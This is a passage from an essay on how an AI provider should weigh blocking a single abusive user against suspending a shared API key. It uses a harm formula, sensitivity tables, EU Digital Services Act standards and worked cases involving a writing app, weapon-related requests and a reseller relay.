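An AI provider can also usually read what people send, so it can refuse one request without blocking anyone. This is a bigger advantage over a network that blocks an address because of its reputation elsewhere than over Wikipedia, which can read every edit. The advantage is smaller when a customer has arranged for the provider to keep no text.

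Mistakes should also be easier to correct with API keys than with IP addresses. A blocked address may be on several lists, which many networks may have copied, whereas a provider can restore a key with one decision.

However, an AI provider can't copy Wikipedia's most useful exception, which let people in Qatar get around the block by logging in to their Wikipedia accounts. The writing app, not the provider, runs its users' accounts, so logging in doesn't get them past the provider's suspension.

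## Choosing an action, with worked cases

An AI provider has more ways to respond than a website that can only block an address, so it needs a way to compare them. For each action, the provider can put a rough dollar value on the misuse that would continue and the harm to innocent users, then choose the action with the smallest total.

### A formula for total harm

For any action, the total expected harm is

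H = rM + NLD

where:

- H is the total expected harm over a chosen period, in dollars
- M is the harm the misuse would do in that period if the provider did nothing
- r is the share of that harm that still happens after the action
- N is the number of innocent users the action affects
- L is the average loss to each of them per day without service
- D is the number of days they go without it, including recovery time, which made up most of Railway's outage

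The first part, rM, is the residual misuse, and the second, NLD, is the collateral harm. M is an average over the possible outcomes, so a provider that thinks there is only a 50% chance that the flagged requests are real misuse should use half the M it would use if it were certain they were.

Suppose the provider is deciding whether to block the identifier of the person abusing the writing app or suspend the app's key for three days. If each of the app's 20,000 users loses $0.50 a day, the suspension costs them about $30,000 in total. The $0.50 is invented, but it is plausible for a product that earns about $0.27 per user per day. The block costs innocent users nothing if it targets the right person.

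Suppose also that 40% of the misuse continues after the block, because the abuser opens new accounts, and 10% continues after the suspension, because the abuser finds another app. Suspension then prevents an extra 30% of the harm, at a cost of $30,000. It is the better choice only if the misuse would do more than $30,000 / 0.3 = $100,000 of harm in those three days.

If C is an action's collateral harm, and the small letters s and b stand for suspension and block, the general rule is to suspend when

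M > (C_s − C_b) / (r_b − r_s)

Suspension can justify its extra harm to innocent users only if less misuse survives it than survives the block (r_s < r_b).

The abuser sends about 20 harmful requests in three days, so the break-even point is an average of $5,000 of harm per request. Fake reviews would do far less harm than that, but real help with a weapon might do that much.

### Adding a third option

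Comparing only two actions can make suspension look better than it is. While the provider blocks the identifier, the operator could also close registrations for three days so the abuser can't open a new account. About 60 new users would wait an average of a day and a half, at a total cost of $45. Suppose the abuser had prepared a few accounts in advance, so 15% of the misuse continued.

| Action | Misuse left | Collateral harm | Total if M is $10,000 | Total if M is $100,000 | Total if M is $1,000,000 |
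|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Block the identifier | 40% | $0 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Block it and close registrations | 15% | $45 | $1,545 | $15,045 | $150,045 |
| Suspend the key | 10% | $30,000 | $31,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |

With this option, suspension is best only if the misuse would do more than about $600,000 of harm, six times the earlier figure. A provider should therefore look for cheap additions to a block before it considers suspending anyone else.

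### Which values matter most

The next table returns to the choice between a block and a suspension, and changes one value at a time.

| Value | Original | Changed to | New break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent users | 20,000 | 300 | $1,500 |
| Innocent users | 20,000 | 40,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss per user per day | $0.50 | $0.38 | $76,000 |
| Loss per user per day | $0.50 | $4.15 | $830,000 |
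| Days without service | 3 | 4, with a day of recovery | $133,000 |
| Misuse surviving a block | 40% | 90% | $37,500 |
| Misuse surviving a block | 40% | 15% | $600,000 |
| Misuse surviving suspension | 10% | 0% | $75,000 |
| Misuse surviving suspension | 10% | 35% | $600,000 |

The number of users makes a large difference, but the provider can often ask the operator for it. It is much harder to find out how much misuse continues after each action, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how often blocked users return. When the two percentages are close, a small error in either can change the answer completely.

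The harm from the misuse varies even more. Over three days, 20 requests for fake reviews would do $200 of harm at $10 each, while 20 requests for scam messages would do $10,000 at $500 each. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 million. The provider should therefore identify the kind of misuse before estimating whether users lose 40 or 60 cents a day.

The two alternative figures for the daily loss come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. The survey asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The estimated average value was $124.50 a month, or $4.15 a day, and the estimated median was $11.40 a month, or $0.38 a day. The formula needs the average, because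 multiplying it by the number of users gives the total loss.

But $4.15 is probably much too high for the writing app, because people in the survey imagined losing every AI tool, while the app's users could switch to another. The answers were also hypothetical. On the other hand, 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation didn't count any value above that. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the survey, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

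If the harm from misuse and the loss to users both build up evenly, the length of a suspension doesn't change whether it is worthwhile, because a one-day suspension costs users a third as much as a three-day one and prevents a third as much harm. Recovery time does change the balance, because the operator has normally closed the abuser's account by then. Another day without service costs the other users $10,000 and prevents almost no harm.

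The loss probably varies from day to day, though. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the ban rose. If the writing app's users adapted as quickly, most of their loss would come at the start. The abuser could adapt too, so as a suspension goes on, it may harm honest users less each day but also stop less misuse.

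### What the formula leaves out

An average doesn't show how unevenly people depend on a product. If 19,000 of the writing app's users lost $0.10 a day and the other 1,000 lost $8.10, the average would still be $0.50, but 5% of the users would bear 81% of the loss. The survey found a similar gap, and frequent use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI.

A provider shouldn't assume that it knows which users a suspension would hurt most, because studies of Italy's ban disagree. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the ban cut the productivity of novice programmers by 15.2%, and that they hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and concluded that less experienced programmers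 became more productive during the ban. Neither study covers people who use AI because of a disability or to write in a second language.

The formula also treats a loss to an innocent person as no worse than an equal loss that the provider fails to prevent. Many people would disagree, especially when the provider causes the innocent person's loss. The provider can account for this by multiplying the collateral harm by a fairness weight. A weight of two would raise the break-even point in the first example from $100,000 to $200,000. There is no correct weight, but choosing one in advance would keep the provider from adjusting it to suit each case.

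Even with a weight, the formula allows small injustices too easily. Wrongly blocking one writer for a year costs about $183 at $0.50 a day, so the provider could calculate a net benefit from blocking dozens of innocent people to stop one scammer. The provider still owes each of them a reason and a way to object, even if each review costs more than $183.

An action can also change how the intermediary behaves later, but this benefit is easy to exaggerate. A provider could justify almost any suspension by assuming it will scare many other operators into hiring moderators. It would be better to count only a specific change, such as this operator adding a payment check, and to weigh it against the downside of operators moving to another provider. If a polite demand would achieve the same change, the provider shouldn't count it as a benefit of suspension.

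### Standards of proportionality

The most detailed published standard is probably in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services. Article 23 in the Council of the EU's text requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider at least the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person provided, the seriousness of the misuse, and the person's intention if the platform can identify it.

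Considering both the number and the share of harmful requests avoids judging a large platform by its flag count alone. In the writing app case, 80% of the abuser's requests are harmful, and all four considerations could support blocking that user. Across the whole app, only 0.02% of requests are harmful and the operator intended no harm, so only the seriousness of the misuse could support suspending the app.

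Article 23 doesn't require a platform to consider the innocent people behind an account it suspends, presumably because it was written for accounts whose holder provided the content. Article 14(4) comes closer, since it requires services to enforce their terms proportionately, with due regard to the rights and interests of "all parties involved", which could reasonably include the other 19,999 writers.

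Article 23 of the DSA probably doesn't bind an AI provider dealing with a shared API key. It applies only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request, whereas an API sends its answer back to the customer. Much AI misuse also isn't manifestly illegal, which the DSA explains as obvious to an ordinary person without any analysis. For example, few ordinary people could tell whether a question about poisons came from a toxicologist or a poisoner.

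Article 14(4) applies more widely, covering all "intermediary services", including those that only transmit or store what users provide. (The term here doesn't mean the holder of an API key.) Legal scholars disagree about whether generative AI fits. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that the user provides only the prompt, while the AI produces the answer, which makes it look more like a publisher. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT counts as a storage service because it keeps users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build, and that the custom versions also give it some features of a platform.

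The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, with extra duties that apply by January 2027, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as giving the reason that ChatGPT answers prompts partly by searching the web.

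This doesn't settle the API's status. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate ChatGPT's chat function in its own right. The API is a separate product from ChatGPT, and an app that uses it may never search the web. The DSA also doesn't apply to services that people reach through an intermediary service but that aren't intermediary services themselves. No court or regulator seems to have decided whether Article 14(4) covers a model's API, so the writing app's operator shouldn't count on it.

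However, the law might bind the operator. If the writing app let people publish their stories on its website, it could count as an online platform and have to follow Article 23 when it suspended its own users.

Google's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026, lists four steps Google may take against misuse of its Gemini API: contacting the customer, temporarily limiting usage, temporarily suspending access and, "as a last resort", closing the account. The order is sensible, and Google says it will include an appeal link when it contacts a customer about a suspension or closure. But Google doesn't promise to try the milder steps first, and none of the four applies to a single end user. Google could therefore take all four steps against a customer with 20,000 users without singling out the one responsible for the misuse.

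### An order of steps

A provider could combine these standards with the formula as follows.

1. Contain the immediate danger. Hold or refuse the requests that look dangerous, from one identifier if possible and otherwise across the key. The provider can do this within minutes and undo it just as quickly.
2. Find out who is responsible. Someone should read a sample of the requests, check for signs of theft or a relay, and ask the operator which account sent them.
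3. Choose the smallest unit that works. Estimate the total harm for at least three actions, including one that combines a block with a small change by the operator.
4. Warn the operator. Give the evidence, say what would resolve the problem, and set a deadline that suits the danger.
5. Set an end date. Any restriction on people the provider hasn't found at fault should expire unless someone decides to renew it.
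6. Review the decision. Someone who didn't make the original decision should check it, with an estimate of how many innocent people it affects.
7. Escalate only on conditions stated in the warning. For example, the provider might withdraw its newest model if the operator hasn't replied in seven days, and suspend the key if the same misuse continues for another seven.

The first step comes before the warning because some misuse needs an immediate response. This order seems consistent with the DSA, which requires a warning before a suspension but leaves platforms free to take other measures against misuse. For a stolen key, the provider should go straight from the second step to cancelling the key.

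The third step is easier if the provider can act on a small unit. OpenAI already approves access to its specialised hacking models for particular projects within an organisation, so it could presumably withdraw that access from one project without affecting the others.

Restrictions that affect innocent users should have an end date, but a confirmed abuser's block can be permanent if there is a way to correct a mistake. OpenAI distinguishes a temporary safety suspension from a permanent closure, and lets customers appeal against warnings as well as closures. Allowing appeals at the warning stage makes sense because correcting a mistaken warning is much easier than restoring an app after a suspension.

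The review shouldn't depend on users complaining quickly, since they may take weeks to find out why an app stopped working for them. The DSA gives people at least six months to complain about a platform's decision, and an AI provider could voluntarily adopt the same period.

### An honest app that sends identifiers

Suppose the writing app's abuser is writing scam messages, and each harmful request does $500 of harm, for a total of $10,000 every three days. The app sends identifiers, and almost all the flagged requests carry the identifier 7c1e09.

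The provider starts by checking each answer to user identifier 7c1e09 before releasing it. A reviewer reads 20 of the requests, confirms that they involve scams and blocks the identifier, which leaves service unchanged for the other users. The provider then sends the operator the times of the requests and asks it to close the account and explain within a week how it will keep the person from returning.

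The block leaves $4,000 of harm over three days. A suspension would leave only $1,000, but preventing that extra $3,000 of harm would cost the other users $30,000.

The best objection is that three days is too short a period to judge by. If 40% of the misuse continues despite every block, the abuser will do about $490,000 of harm over a year. One painful suspension might persuade the operator to require a payment card for new accounts. If that requirement cut the share to 10%, it would prevent about $365,000 of harm a year, far more than the suspension cost.

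An honest operator will probably change its registration when asked, without the pressure this argument assumes it needs, and the suspension alone would stop the misuse for only three days. The provider can demand the payment check, allow two weeks for it, and have the operator close registrations whenever the abuser returns in the meantime. It should also weigh the harm the check would do to honest people without cards. If the operator ignores the demand, the provider has much less reason to treat the app as honest, and the longer calculation starts to favour harsher action.

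### The same app without identifiers

Now suppose the app sends no user identifiers, and over two days the provider sees a series of requests that look like successive steps towards a biological weapon. An expert reviewer thinks they are serious. The requests may come from one person or several. The provider can't wait a week for the app's developer to reply, because a single good answer from the model might be enough help to build the weapon.

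The provider can immediately refuse every flagged biology request on the key. This affects few innocent people, since the app produces only about 33 false flags a day across all subjects. But if the classifier caught 84% of the dangerous requests, as OpenAI's did in its difficult test, the other 16%, about one a day, would still get through.

Next, the provider should consider removing only the dangerous capability. If an older model can't help with the weapon but can edit cover letters nearly as well, moving the whole app to it might cost each user $0.05 a day instead of $0.50, for a total of $3,000 over three days. Switching models would probably stop as much misuse as a suspension, so the provider should choose it if the app can switch quickly.

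Suppose the app can't switch, or the older model is dangerous too. The provider could suspend the key for six hours while it phones the operator, whose logs may show who sent the requests. This would cost the users about $2,500. If refusing flagged requests leaves 16% of the harm and suspension leaves 10%, suspension is better when the expected harm from six hours of misuse is more than $2,500 / 0.06, or about $42,000. A one in 240,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster reaches that threshold. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but an expert who thought the threat was serious would probably put it higher.

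A critic could fairly object that this reasoning justifies far too many suspensions. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh a few thousand dollars of inconvenience, so the provider could suspend any key whenever someone mentioned a virus.

The provider can test its reasoning by adding up the effects of all alarms of the same kind. If it gets 1,000 a year and suspends a key for six hours each time, innocent users of apps like this one lose $2.5 million a year. The suspensions are worthwhile only if the misuse behind these alarms would cause a $10 billion disaster at least once every 240 years or so when the provider refused only the flagged requests. Experts can disagree about whether that is plausible. If the provider lowered its threshold for an alarm and got 100,000 a year, the suspensions would be worthwhile only if such a disaster would otherwise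 happen about once every two and a half years, which is hard to believe.

The same test shows when suspension is pointless. If the abuser could get equally good help from another company's model within an hour, suspending the key might reduce the danger only about as much as refusing the requests would. The innocent users would then lose $2,500 for little or no added safety.

The operator could also object that it broke no rule, because identifiers are optional. That is true, and a good reason not to treat the suspension as a punishment. But the provider can warn customers of this risk in advance, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity rules. An operator that has been warned can't reasonably be surprised when the provider has no narrower option, though the operator's users never saw the warning.

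The suspension should end as soon as the operator finds and closes the account. If the operator has no useful logs, the provider could restore access in stages, starting with the 5,000 paying users once the app sends identifiers for them. The provider would find it hard to justify leaving all 20,000 users without service for more than a day or two while the app's developers rebuild the login system.

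### A relay with ordinary developers among its buyers

Suppose a relay has 2,000 buyers spread over 40 accounts. About 100 of the buyers are misusing the model. The other 1,900 include developers whose products have 15,000 end users between them. The provider has found the misuse in one account and has good evidence linking it to the other 39.

Suppose that closing all 40 accounts together would cost the 1,900 ordinary buyers $2 a day each and the 15,000 end users $0.50 a day each for the two days it takes them to find another source, a total of $22,600. Closing only one account would cost a fortieth as much, about $565. But suppose 95% of the misuse would continue if the provider closed one account, and 50% if it closed them all. Closing them all is then better if the misuse, left alone, would do more than about $49,000 of harm before the relay recovered.

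Some people would argue that the buyers' losses shouldn't count at all. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers to resell access to their accounts, so the relay had no right to sell what the buyers bought. Many buyers also know they are getting around a regional restriction.

These buyers have a weaker claim to keep their access, because a provider has no duty to preserve a service it has banned, even if they have come to depend on it. Similarly, someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle generally has to give it back and can ask only the seller for a refund. But a student who loses access to a model the night before a deadline is harmed just as much if the relay was unauthorised. The provider should still count that loss in the formula, and avoid causing it if a narrower action would work as well.

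What the buyers knew should affect the fairness weight instead. A buyer who knowingly risked a ban has less reason to complain about being harmed by someone else's misuse, so the provider might count that buyer's loss once and double the loss to people who had no way of knowing, such as the 15,000 end users. This would raise the break-even point from about $49,000 to about $81,000. Losses to buyers who paid the official price and thought the relay was legitimate should also be doubled, though the provider can rarely identify these buyers.

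A better objection is that closing the accounts may achieve little. In this example, half the misuse returns. If 90% returned, closing all 40 accounts would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about $440,000. The provider should therefore close all the accounts together or leave them all open, and try to make replacements harder to open. It could also announce that the seller was unauthorised and explain how buyers in supported countries can open their own accounts. An explanation in an error message would reach only the relay, whose operator has no reason to pass it on.

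The supposed relay might also be an honest gateway. In *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying customer wrote that they couldn't tell whether running their own gateway had triggered a suspension. This is only the customer's account of a single case, but such a mistake could do a lot of harm.

If there were a 20% chance that the 40 accounts belonged to an honest gateway with 100,000 end users, the risk of wrongly cutting off those users would alone add $20,000 to the expected cost of a two-day closure. If the misuse was mostly spam, it would then make sense for the provider to spend two days checking the company's documents. If someone behind the accounts was getting help with a weapon, the provider should refuse dangerous requests on all 40 accounts while it checked, and close the accounts at once if the refusals weren't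 working.
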